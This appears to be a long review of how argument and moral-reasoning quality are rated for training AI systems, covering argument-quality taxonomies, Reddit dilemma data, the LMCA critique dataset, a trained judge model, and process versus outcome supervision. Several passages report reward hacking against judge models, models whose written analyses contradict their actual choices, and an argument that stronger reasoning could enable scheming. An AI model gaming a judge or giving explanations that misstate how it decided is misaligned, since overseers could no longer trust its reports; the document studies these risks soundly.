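The scores so far combine several things that philosophers and students of rhetoric have long kept apart. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, reviewed this older work and organised it into a taxonomy with three main kinds of quality:

| Kind of quality | What it requires | More specific dimensions |
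|---|---|---|
| Logical (cogency) | The premises give good support to the conclusion | Premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient |
| Rhetorical (effectiveness) | The argument persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, good arrangement |
| Dialectical (reasonableness) | The argument helps people resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | Acceptability to the audience, relevance to the issue, answers to likely objections |

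A rating for overall quality brings the total to 15 dimensions. "Real friends don't lie" might do well on clarity and emotional appeal. It would do badly on sufficiency because it ignores the chance that Tom is wrong about the novel and answers no objections. A developer could use the separate ratings to reward a model for cogency without also rewarding emotional appeal.

Under the taxonomy, a premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, even if it is false. Argumentation theorists adopted this standard because the truth is often unclear. A reader with no reason to doubt the claim about the $5 mosquito net could therefore rate it as acceptable, although it is very misleading. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) argue that dialectical considerations have come to dominate research on argument quality at the expense of logical ideas such as validity and soundness.

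To test the taxonomy, three experts rated 320 arguments in Habernal and Gurevych's collection on every dimension, using a scale of 1 to 3. The researchers had rewritten the guidelines after an earlier trial with seven annotators produced very low agreement, but agreement was still modest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the two experts who agreed most ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, with 0.44 for cogency. All three experts gave the same rating between 17% and 45% of the time, depending on the dimension.

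At least two of the three raters agreed in 87.5% to 98% of cases, but with only three possible ratings, at least two of three people choosing at random would agree 78% of the time.

The experts' ratings of cogency and effectiveness were also strongly correlated, at 0.81. Cogent arguments may usually persuade people, or the experts may have let a general impression influence every rating. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the experts only estimated effectiveness and nobody measured whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

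Of the 304 texts that all three experts considered arguments, only one got a majority rating of 3 for answering likely objections, and 231 got a 1. Training on this collection would therefore give a model hardly any good examples of answering objections, a skill that is central to moral reasoning.

### Do the public and the experts agree?

Wachsmuth and colleagues think that Habernal and Gurevych's labels measure rhetorical effectiveness. *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, a second paper by Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), compared the workers' choices with the experts' ratings for 736 pairs. The correlation was 0.64 for overall quality and 0.59 for both cogency and effectiveness, on a scale from −1 to 1. The workers tended to prefer arguments that the experts considered better. Because the correlations for cogency and effectiveness are identical, they provide no evidence about which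 of the two the workers were responding to.

The researchers also had 102 members of the public rate the 304 arguments on all 15 dimensions. When they averaged ten ratings per argument, agreement with the experts was 0.54 for appropriate style, 0.27 for cogency, 0.18 for whether the premises were sufficient and −0.17 for whether the argument answered likely objections. These averages suggest that the public can recognise a suitable tone much better than a gap in the reasoning, but the pattern depends on how the ratings are combined. When the researchers gave more weight to reliable raters, agreement fell to 0.26 for style and rose to 0.31 for sufficient premises. Agreement was lowest for answering objections with both methods.

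Wachsmuth (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained models to predict the experts' ratings from the text alone. The models had moderate success on most dimensions, but this collection also had a length bias, which made the results less trustworthy. Using expert ratings therefore doesn't necessarily remove the cues that a model can exploit.

### The moral reasons people give on Reddit

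The collections described so far contain some moral questions, such as whether parents should spank their children, but few everyday dilemmas like Tom's. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) gathered 22,451 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, along with the replies, which typically give a verdict and a reason for it. Because models tend to side with the narrator and may have memorised popular posts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma in more neutral terms. They kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. These come with 51,776 human judgments, each with a written rationale.

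They also asked ten models for a verdict and rationale on each dilemma, once for every human judgment. The models came close to the human split when people largely agreed, but not when people disagreed. On the most contested dilemmas, GPT models' approval rates differed from people's by about 34 percentage points. If half of the people approved, a typical GPT model would approve about 84% or 16% of the time.

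To compare the reasons, Russo and colleagues used a program to extract the values that each rationale appealed to. It produced 3,783 different descriptions, which the researchers grouped into 60 values with the help of GPT-4o-mini and five human reviewers. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, including autonomy, care and honesty. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Child welfare and communication were among the values that models neglected.

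A wider range of values is not necessarily better. Dozens of commenters will raise more considerations than one model answering repeatedly, and some will be irrelevant. The count also gives a passing remark about loyalty the same weight as a well-argued point about it. Still, the gap is a concern if a model keeps missing considerations that would matter to the person asking. For example, if the model always responds to Tom's question by discussing Maya's autonomy, it may never mention that her children depend on her salary.

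Russo and colleagues then prompted models with values that people often raise on the same topic. This improved the models' match with human judgments by 64.3% and the diversity of their values by 13.1%. The models got the values from the prompt, though, so the improvement doesn't show that they had learned when each value matters.

The dataset also records only the reasons people offered, not whether anyone else accepted them. A developer who wanted that information would have to show the reasons to other people, preferably including some who had reached the opposite verdict, and ask for their reactions.

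### Asking directly about the quality of moral reasoning

Kilov and colleagues asked the public to judge moral reasoning instead of choosing the more convincing argument. In their first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 moral scenarios from published datasets. The researchers used the best human response to each scenario. Then 590 people compared pairs of responses on five questions:

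- Which response better identified the morally important features of the case?
- Which did better at weighing them?
- Which gave better reasons for why they matter?
- Which combined the reasons into a clearer conclusion?
- Which better identified further information that might be relevant?

The models did as well as or better than the human responses on every question. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, on identifying important features. In the study's statistical model, its score of 0.33 means it would beat the human response about 58% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^(−0.33)) = 0.58.

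On average, 72.4% of raters chose the more popular response in each comparison. This is better than chance, but by less than it may seem, because about 12 people judged each comparison and random choices would produce an average majority of about 61%.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios. Kilov and colleagues removed morally loaded language and left the important features among irrelevant details, so respondents had to work out what mattered. The 586 people who judged the responses rated three models significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the important features. Two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, had beaten the human responses on the same question in the first experiment. The other three models showed no significant difference from people. All six models are now old, so the result is more useful for designing tests than for judging current models.

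Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in writing style may have influenced the raters. But the reversal is some evidence that style was not the only influence. The models presumably wrote in much the same way in both experiments, so they should have kept their advantage if raters were only rewarding fluent prose. The raters apparently noticed when a fluent answer missed the point, at least when they could compare it with an answer that didn't.

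The second experiment also included responses from professional moral philosophers, and the raters did not consider them better than those of ordinary people. Philosophical training may not help much with everyday cases, or it may help in ways the public can't recognize. We can't tell which from public ratings alone. Finding out would require judges with some independent claim to expertise, such as the specialists who rated philosophical arguments for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025).

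### Which scores measure quality?

The paired choices measure how convincing paid strangers find an argument, and the deltas measure how convincing one interested reader finds it. IBM's score measures how usable an argument seems in a speech, which combines clear writing, relevance and expected persuasiveness. When experts compared arguments from the top and bottom fifths of IBM's collection, the largest differences were in effectiveness and relevance to the issue. The experts' ratings of cogency are meant to measure argument quality directly, but they are too noisy to distinguish arguments of similar strength. Kilov and colleagues' questions are also about quality, but the answers can only show what the public perceives as good reasoning.

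Convincingness can still be a useful guide to quality when arguments differ greatly. If workers called an argument abusive or nonsensical, experts nearly always rated it below the other argument in the pair, although this finding is based on only a few dozen pairs of each kind. IBM's scores follow a similar pattern. New annotators preferred the higher-scoring argument every time when two scores differed by more than 0.75, but only 66% of the time when they differed by 0.25 or less.

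This is a problem for reinforcement learning, because a current language model rarely misspells a word or wanders off the topic. Most of its arguments would already score near the top of these scales, where the ratings are least informative about quality. Further training would have to rely on small differences in score, which may come from an extra example, a longer explanation or an impressive number that nobody checked. A developer could more safely use public ratings to discard the worst arguments, and find another way to choose among the rest.

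## Expert ratings of arguments and judge models trained on them

Public ratings can separate decent arguments from terrible ones, but a model that recognises good reasons must also separate good arguments from ones that only look good. Cooper and colleagues had a few specialists do this, spending 5 to 15 minutes on even a short example. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has since allowed the most direct test so far of whether a model can learn from people's evaluations of arguments.

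Each item in LMCA consists of a position text, a critique of it, and ratings of the critique. The 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including normative ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Most of the positions came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each.

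### Why arguments might be easier to rate than conclusions

The dataset covers what Cooper and colleagues call conceptual questions. People can't look up the answers to these questions and have no accepted method for finding them, but they can make progress by debating arguments. Whether Tom should tell Maya that her novel is weak is a conceptual question, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer.

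Cooper and colleagues claim that people can rate arguments about these questions more easily, and with less dispute, than they can rate the conclusions. They think rating arguments is easier still when raters know which other arguments and considerations have already been raised, and sometimes when they rate one aspect of an argument at a time.

Their main example is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Philosophers have not settled whether it is true. One objection is that people's reactions to trolley cases seem to depend on more than the consequences. Another is that the total amount of well-being could be infinite, and adding to an infinite total leaves it unchanged.

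Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism could agree on a lot about these objections. Both are sensible if the utilitarian hasn't answered them. The trolley objection is more central, but it always relies on intuition, while the infinity objection is harder to dispute. A rater needs to know what the utilitarian said, because the infinity objection hardly matters if the utilitarian has already limited the theory to finite cases.

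As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This support is reasonable but limited, because two philosophers can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about how strong it is.

They also claim that rating arguments helps people reach conclusions, because people typically answer philosophical questions by constructing and considering arguments. This claim has less support. If Haidt is right that reasoning usually follows judgment, the arguments may not be what leads people to their conclusions. Someone also has to combine the ratings. If one objection to telling Maya the truth is rated 0.4 and another 0.6, Tom still has to decide what to do.

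### The rubric

The specialists score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute the claims it attacks? |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critique means? |
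| Dead weight | How much of the critique adds nothing to its argument? |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one point? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Suppose the position is that Tom should tell Maya the truth because her book is weak and she is about to give up her salary. A critic replies that Tom isn't an editor and could be wrong about the book. The position depends heavily on Tom's opinion, so a rater might give the critique 0.9 for centrality. The critic has raised a doubt without showing that Tom is wrong, so the rater might give it 0.4 for strength. Multiplying the two gives 0.36, so someone who had found the position convincing should lose about a third of their confidence in it.

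The product of the two scores matters more than either score alone, because raters often cannot tell whether a critique weakly attacks a central claim or strongly attacks a minor one. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't try to resolve disagreements about the two scores separately.

Several of the rubric's rules exclude cues that influence ordinary readers. An objection is not stronger because it is stated more confidently or because it appeals to authority, such as the fact that most philosophers reject a view. A complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight unless the critic names the complexities and explains why they matter. A critic who disagrees without giving a reason should get a low score.

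LMCA still leaves a little room for style, because the overall score starts from the product of strength and centrality and then allows an adjustment. Good writing and insight might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if it is unclear and full of errors.

Raters do not see who or what wrote a critique, but Cooper and colleagues admit that they can often recognise a language model's writing. A rater who expects models to argue badly might therefore give their critiques lower ratings without realising it.

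### Aunt Dahlia and the is-ought gap

Many philosophers think that no claim about what ought to be follows from purely descriptive premises. One position in LMCA offers a counterexample. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Both premises seem purely descriptive, and together they imply that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

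According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". But the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone can report that she believes in ghosts without claiming that ghosts exist. Three specialists gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

Another critique is that the second premise already includes an "ought" implicitly. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The specialists rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

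The two critiques begin with the same sentence and agree that the argument fails. Anyone who rated them only by their conclusions would have to give them the same score, so the pair illustrates how much information a rating of the reasoning can add.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9, one of its largest mistakes on the dataset. In its written reasoning, the model identified the first premise as describing a belief, but then accepted that the belief's content implicitly introduces a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some errors of this kind.

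### How far the specialists agreed

Cooper and colleagues compare two sets of ratings by taking a weighted average of the differences between them. The overall score has a weight of 0.5, the product of strength and centrality 0.2, clarity and correctness 0.1 each, and the last two dimensions 0.05 each. Opus 4 and Cooper differed on the bad critique by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so the distance between them was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. The distance between Cooper and Linh Chi Nguyen, another of the specialists, was only 0.045.

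For a more systematic test, four people rated 52 randomly chosen critiques, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. They initially rated the critiques without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed the results for 7 to 8 hours over two meetings, with instructions to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

Each person's initial ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their ratings after the discussion differed from it by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from it by 0.169. The comparison favours the people somewhat, since they produced the average themselves, but even their initial, independent ratings were closer to it than the model's.

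Some of the improvement came from rechecking alone. Cooper rechecked nearly all of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also look at ratings by the best judge models, but these seemed to help much less than the rechecking itself.

The discussion reduced most of the large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. The theory predicts this, but it is only one case. The test did not have the same people rate conclusions, so it shows that specialists can rate arguments fairly consistently, but not how much easier this is than rating conclusions consistently.

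Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible. The other two concerned moral and political questions.

In the first of these, the position was that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can. The critic imagined one person born without legs and another whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live with the same limitation, so it seems strange to call only the second unfree to walk. Raters differed over how compelling they found the example, so their overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.

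The other position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critic answered that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Ratings of this objection ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes relocating people presumably knows that this restricts their choice, and the raters disagreed about how far the position had already accounted for the objection.

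In both cases, the raters understood the critique but disagreed about how much a consideration should count. Everyday moral questions, including Tom's, often depend on such weighing. Cooper and colleagues found that differences in interpretation caused far more disagreement than differences in intuition, but that may be less true of a dataset of only cases like Tom's.

Some disagreements also came from missing context. One position compares selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child with deafening a newborn baby. A critic could reply that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off, and that the child selected would otherwise not have existed. Many people find that principle attractive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it, and a rater who takes them into account will give the reply a lower score than one who doesn't. Adding the relevant background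 to the position text would clarify what the rater should assume.

### How close models are to the specialists

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of LMCA than the 2025 one, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings in total. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques.

LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and two other benchmarks make up 20% each. One tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever gives a higher probability to two claims both being true than to one of them being true. The other consists of multiple-choice questions on decision theory.

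Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the LMCA score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the specialists' average, multiplied by 100. The score measures whether a model's ratings rise and fall with the specialists', so a model that rated every critique 0.2 too high could still get a perfect score.

The specialists' ratings contain some noise, so even the best possible judge would probably score about 85 on LMCA. If it also got full marks on the other two benchmarks, its index score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The highest index score as of 10 August 2026 was 73.6, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Since the other benchmarks can contribute at most 40 points, Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027.

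A model that reached the ceiling would match these specialists about as well as their own consistency allows. Its score could not show whether it judged arguments better than they do. If it detected a flaw that they had all missed, its score would go down.

The index is meant to make models more useful in research on the risks of advanced AI, where experiments cannot answer many of the questions. williawa (2026) opposes this kind of improvement in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, arguing that current systems are safe largely because their conceptual reasoning is weak. In williawa's view, today's models already have somewhat wrong goals, and better reasoning would help turn those goals into scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The advocates williawa is responding to accept that this could happen but expect safety research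 to benefit more. Neither prediction is easy to test with a benchmark.

### Training a judge on the ratings

A model can score well on LMCA without being trained on it. A developer who wants to know whether a model can learn from the ratings therefore has to train it on some of them and test it on the rest. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, reports such an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

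Researchers usually let a judge model reason in writing before it gives a rating. Training a model to do this by imitation would require excellent written reasoning about each critique, and LMCA contains few written comments. Specialists can rate a critique much more easily than they can write exemplary reasoning about it. The researchers therefore asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning first. Before training, Qwen was only slightly less accurate without the reasoning.

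The model assigns a probability to each of the ten digits, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by these probabilities. If it assigns 50% each to 6 and 8, its rating is 7. Training only on this average would have allowed odd solutions, such as producing a 5 by putting half of the probability on 2 and half on 8.

The researchers instead trained the model to match a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on the specialist's rating. If that rating corresponds to *y* on the 0 to 9 scale, the target probability for each digit *k* is proportional to exp(−(*k* − *y*)²/2σ²), where σ sets the width of the curve. With σ = 1 and a rating of 7, the target would put about 40% on 7, 24% each on 6 and 8, and 5% each on 5 and 9. Training minimises −Σ target(*k*) × log *p*(*k*), where *p*(*k*) is the model's probability for the digit. It therefore penalises a near miss much less than a distant one,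 which makes sense because a specialist who chose 7 could easily have chosen 6.

The test measures whether the judge can tell which of two critiques of the same position is better. If it picks the wrong one, its error is the difference between the specialist's two ratings. If it rates them equally, its error is half that difference. Ranking a critique rated 0.43 above one rated 0.45 adds only 0.02, while preferring the bad Aunt Dahlia critique to the good one would add a full point by Cooper's ratings. On the 2025 version of LMCA, random ratings produced an average error of 0.173.

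The researchers divided their data into training and test sets in five different ways. The trained judge beat the original Qwen on the test set every time. It closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that reasoned in writing first. On one of the five splits, the researchers also tried training for longer, with fewer critiques:

| Judge | Error in English | Error in Mandarin translation |
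|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 passes through 343 critiques | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 passes through 262 critiques | 0.053 | 0.055 |

Longer training cut the original error by about half. The last row comes from a single split, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but a few hundred careful ratings clearly made a substantial difference. The researchers conclude that the model already had much of the ability it needed and that training helped bring it out. This is plausible, since 262 critiques could hardly teach a model philosophy from scratch.

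### What the judge may have learned

Most of the improvement came from recognising weak critiques. One test set included 58 model-written critiques that the specialist had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen gave these an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that highly. Among equally weak critiques written by people, the share rated 0.9 or higher fell from 10% to zero.

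The drop to zero partly reflects a general lowering of scores. The average overall rating in the 2025 version of LMCA was only a little above 0.3, so a judge could learn to avoid very high ratings without getting better at distinguishing good critiques from bad ones. The ranking results are more informative because subtracting the same amount from every rating would not change the order.

The researchers suggest that the original model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. They also point out that the weak critiques were not a typical sample of what models write. Cooper's team had used judge models to help choose critiques for LMCA, looking for ones on which the best judges disagreed and including some weak ones because those judges had wrongly rated them highly.

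The judge could have learned a simpler cue, namely who wrote the critique. In LMCA, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while long critiques by Cooper and colleagues are almost always strong and have a distinctive style. Recognising the writer could therefore lower the judge's error, but the judge would then reject a good objection because a model wrote it.

To test whether the judge had only memorised particular phrases, the researchers reworded the critiques. The judge kept its advantage over the original Qwen, which rules this out. Translation into Mandarin gave mixed results after three passes, with the trained judge doing worse than the original on two of the five splits. The longer training run suggests that the extra passes may fix this.

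However, the original Qwen also gave the reworded critiques nearly the same ratings, so the rewording must not have removed whatever led it to overrate weak critiques. It may have misinterpreted the arguments, or it may have responded to features that a paraphrase preserves, such as the kinds of objection that models often raise. The trained judge could be using those same features to lower its ratings.

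A more informative test would be the one suggested earlier for reward models, which compares an argument with a version that keeps its style but damages its reasoning. The two Aunt Dahlia critiques are nearly such a pair, and a judge that had learned only to recognise authors would have no basis for choosing between them.

### One specialist's judgment, and ethics

Even a perfect score on such pairs would show only that the judge agrees with the people who decided which critique had the mistake. In LMCA, that is mainly Cooper. When one person supplies nearly all the ratings for both training and testing, a model can improve its score by learning her habits as well as her insights. For example, if she rates arguments from analogy too highly, a judge that does the same will score better on the test.

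The other specialists' ratings provide a partial check. On 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated in the 2025 version, Oesterheld differed from Cooper by 0.139 on the weighted measure, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. But there are few raters, and many of them work together on similar questions. They may share assumptions that eight hours of discussion would not bring up, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have given different results. Repeating the test with, say, a Kantian, a theologian and a hospital ethicist would show how much of the agreement depends on a common background.

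The judge would also need testing on moral arguments specifically. LMCA covers many subjects, and the judge's total error on it could fall because the judge improved at decision theory while remaining poor at ethics. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, suggests that ethics may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other research that experiments cannot settle. Good ethical reasoning may also be more specific to humans than objectively correct. Both possibilities add to the earlier doubt about whether skill at weighing reasons carries over from other subjects.

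The dataset's format also leaves out much of this weighing, because raters score one objection to one position at a time and never have to weigh all the arguments for honesty against all the arguments for kindness. The judge also learned only from the overall ratings, not the more detailed scores. A developer could instead train on the product of strength and centrality, which would remove the small bonus for good writing.

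So far the judge has only rated existing critiques. The researchers say a natural next step is to train another model to satisfy the judge, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. None of the weak critiques in the test came from a model trained to fool this judge. A model trained that way could find new kinds of bad argument that the judge overrates, and finding the flaw in each suspicious example would then take someone another 5 to 15 minutes.

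## Feedback on reasoning compared with feedback on outcomes

A single score for a whole argument doesn't identify which parts of it were good or bad. Process supervision avoids this problem by scoring each step. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, as a verdict label does. Most experiments comparing the two use mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and people mostly agree about the steps.

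### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison. The DeepMind researchers used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For outcome supervision, they had one version of their language model write many solutions to each problem, then trained it further on those that ended in the right number. They trained another version to imitate complete solutions that people had written, which counts as process supervision because the training text includes every step.

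The researchers measured how often each version gave a wrong answer, and how often a correct answer came with at least one wrong step. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions to every problem. Either the most common answer won or a reward model helped to choose the solution:

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
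| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both kinds of training led to about the same number of right answers, but with outcome supervision, more of those answers came from bad reasoning. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2, but it also wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", an error that would not lower its score if only the final answer were checked.

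Surprisingly, the reward model trained on answers agreed with people's step labels more often (85%) than with the answer-based labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold in other subjects, because in mathematics wrong steps rarely lead to the right answer.

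*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this effect into a training method. The method rewards a model only for correctly judging a solution's outcome, but the model also gets better at checking steps. This works when the validity of the steps determines the outcome.

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision. It used harder problems than DeepMind's study, from the MATH dataset, and a stronger model, GPT-4. It also had about 800,000 step labels, while DeepMind had fewer than 10,000. The researchers trained only reward models. A separate model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest.

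The reward model trained on steps estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 0.95^10, or about 60%. If one of those steps drops to 10%, the score falls to about 6%.

With this reward model, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. It also scored 72.9% on 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams. On the same exam questions, it scored 63.8% with a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% by taking the most common answer.

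The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and used their best large reward model in place of human labellers. Labelling each step worked best, followed by giving each whole solution a single label from the large model. Checking only the final answer did worst, probably because the check also approved solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

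Lightman and colleagues think their results differ from DeepMind's mainly because they had more labels. In their data, a small amount of process supervision worked about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision became the better method as the number of labels grew. Their harder problems may also have contributed to the difference. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so labeling a solution "wrong" does little to help a reward model find the error. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because process supervision improved reasoning in DeepMind's experiment even though it hardly changed the number of right answers.

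### How researchers label steps

DeepMind's annotators saw a reference solution beside the model's solution and marked the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that contained incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers then labelled every earlier step correct and every step from the mistake onwards incorrect.

OpenAI's labellers rated each step as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mainly gave them solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, because these exposed the model's mistakes. In experiments with smaller models, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues chose some of the weak critiques in LMCA in a similar way.

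Software can also label the steps if the correct answer is known. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) does this by having a model finish a problem several times from the first few steps of a solution. Those steps are probably sound if some attempts reach the known answer, and probably contain a mistake if none do.

The software can find the first mistake without testing every step. Suppose a 16-step solution ends in the wrong answer. The software first tries several times to finish the problem from step 8. If some attempts succeed, the mistake must come later, so it tries again from step 12. Four tests like this are enough to find the first mistake.

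These labels record whether a model can still reach the answer after a given step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A strong model may recover from an earlier mistake, and a weak one may fail after a correct step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between people, who label more accurately, and software, which produces many more labels. Some projects start with a small set of human labels and expand it automatically.

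Process supervision is still vulnerable to reward hacking, no matter who supplies the labels. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training a model directly on a reward model's scores for its reasoning steps can raise those scores without improving the reasoning.

### Replacing the judge with a program

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, avoid this problem by having a program check the steps, a method they call verifiable process supervision. They test it mainly on chess. They first train a language model to analyse candidate moves in a fixed format that includes whether each move captures a piece, how play might continue and how likely the move is to win. Then they use reinforcement learning, with the chess engine Stockfish supplying the correct values.

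The model's reward depends on the format of its answer, its chosen move and the accuracy of its claims. For example, an estimated chance of winning gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure and no credit if it is at least 10 points off. Credit falls linearly between these limits, so an error of 5 points earns about half. The program also checks whether the model chose the move it had rated highest. As training goes on, the claims that are hardest for the model count for more.

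For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained the same models with no reward for the accuracy of their claims:

| Model | Training | Best move chosen | Choice matches the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Format only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format, then outcome rewards | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format, then checked claims and outcomes | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
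| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format, then outcome rewards | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format, then checked claims and outcomes | 54.5% | 98.5% |

Outcome rewards greatly improved the moves but made the written analysis worse. The Llama-based model ended up contradicting its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Rewarding accurate claims prevented this without making the moves worse. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K with a very small model. Both kinds of training led to about 76% correct answers, but 90.5% of arithmetic steps were correct with checked claims, compared with 65.8% with outcome rewards.

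These results suggest that if training rewards only a model's moral advice, its explanations can become less reliable even as the advice improves. A person who reads the explanation to decide whether to trust the advice would then be worse off than before.

Kim and colleagues also tried using a judge model, as a developer would probably have to do in ethics. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, rated each analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and training rewarded high ratings. The trained model often wrote informal "thinking-out-loud" analyses. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge treated an exploratory, self-questioning style as a sign of careful reasoning, whether or not the claims were correct.

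Two other judge models then graded the results from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.2 for the model trained with a judge and 3.4 for the one trained on checked claims. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 2.6 and 3.5. The explanation about style comes from reading the analyses, not from a controlled test, and a better judge might be less swayed by style. But the same thing could happen in ethics. A model could fill its reply to Tom with phrases like "But wait, is that fair to Maya?" without addressing whether she has any savings.

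Even a perfect check covers only the reasoning a model writes down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Feedback on written steps may therefore change how a model explains its decisions without changing how it makes them.

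### What does not carry over to ethics

A developer would need a correct answer to Tom's question before using these methods on it. OpenAI's labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem, and DeepMind's annotators saw a whole solution. The software that labels steps by repeatedly finishing a solution also needs a correct answer.

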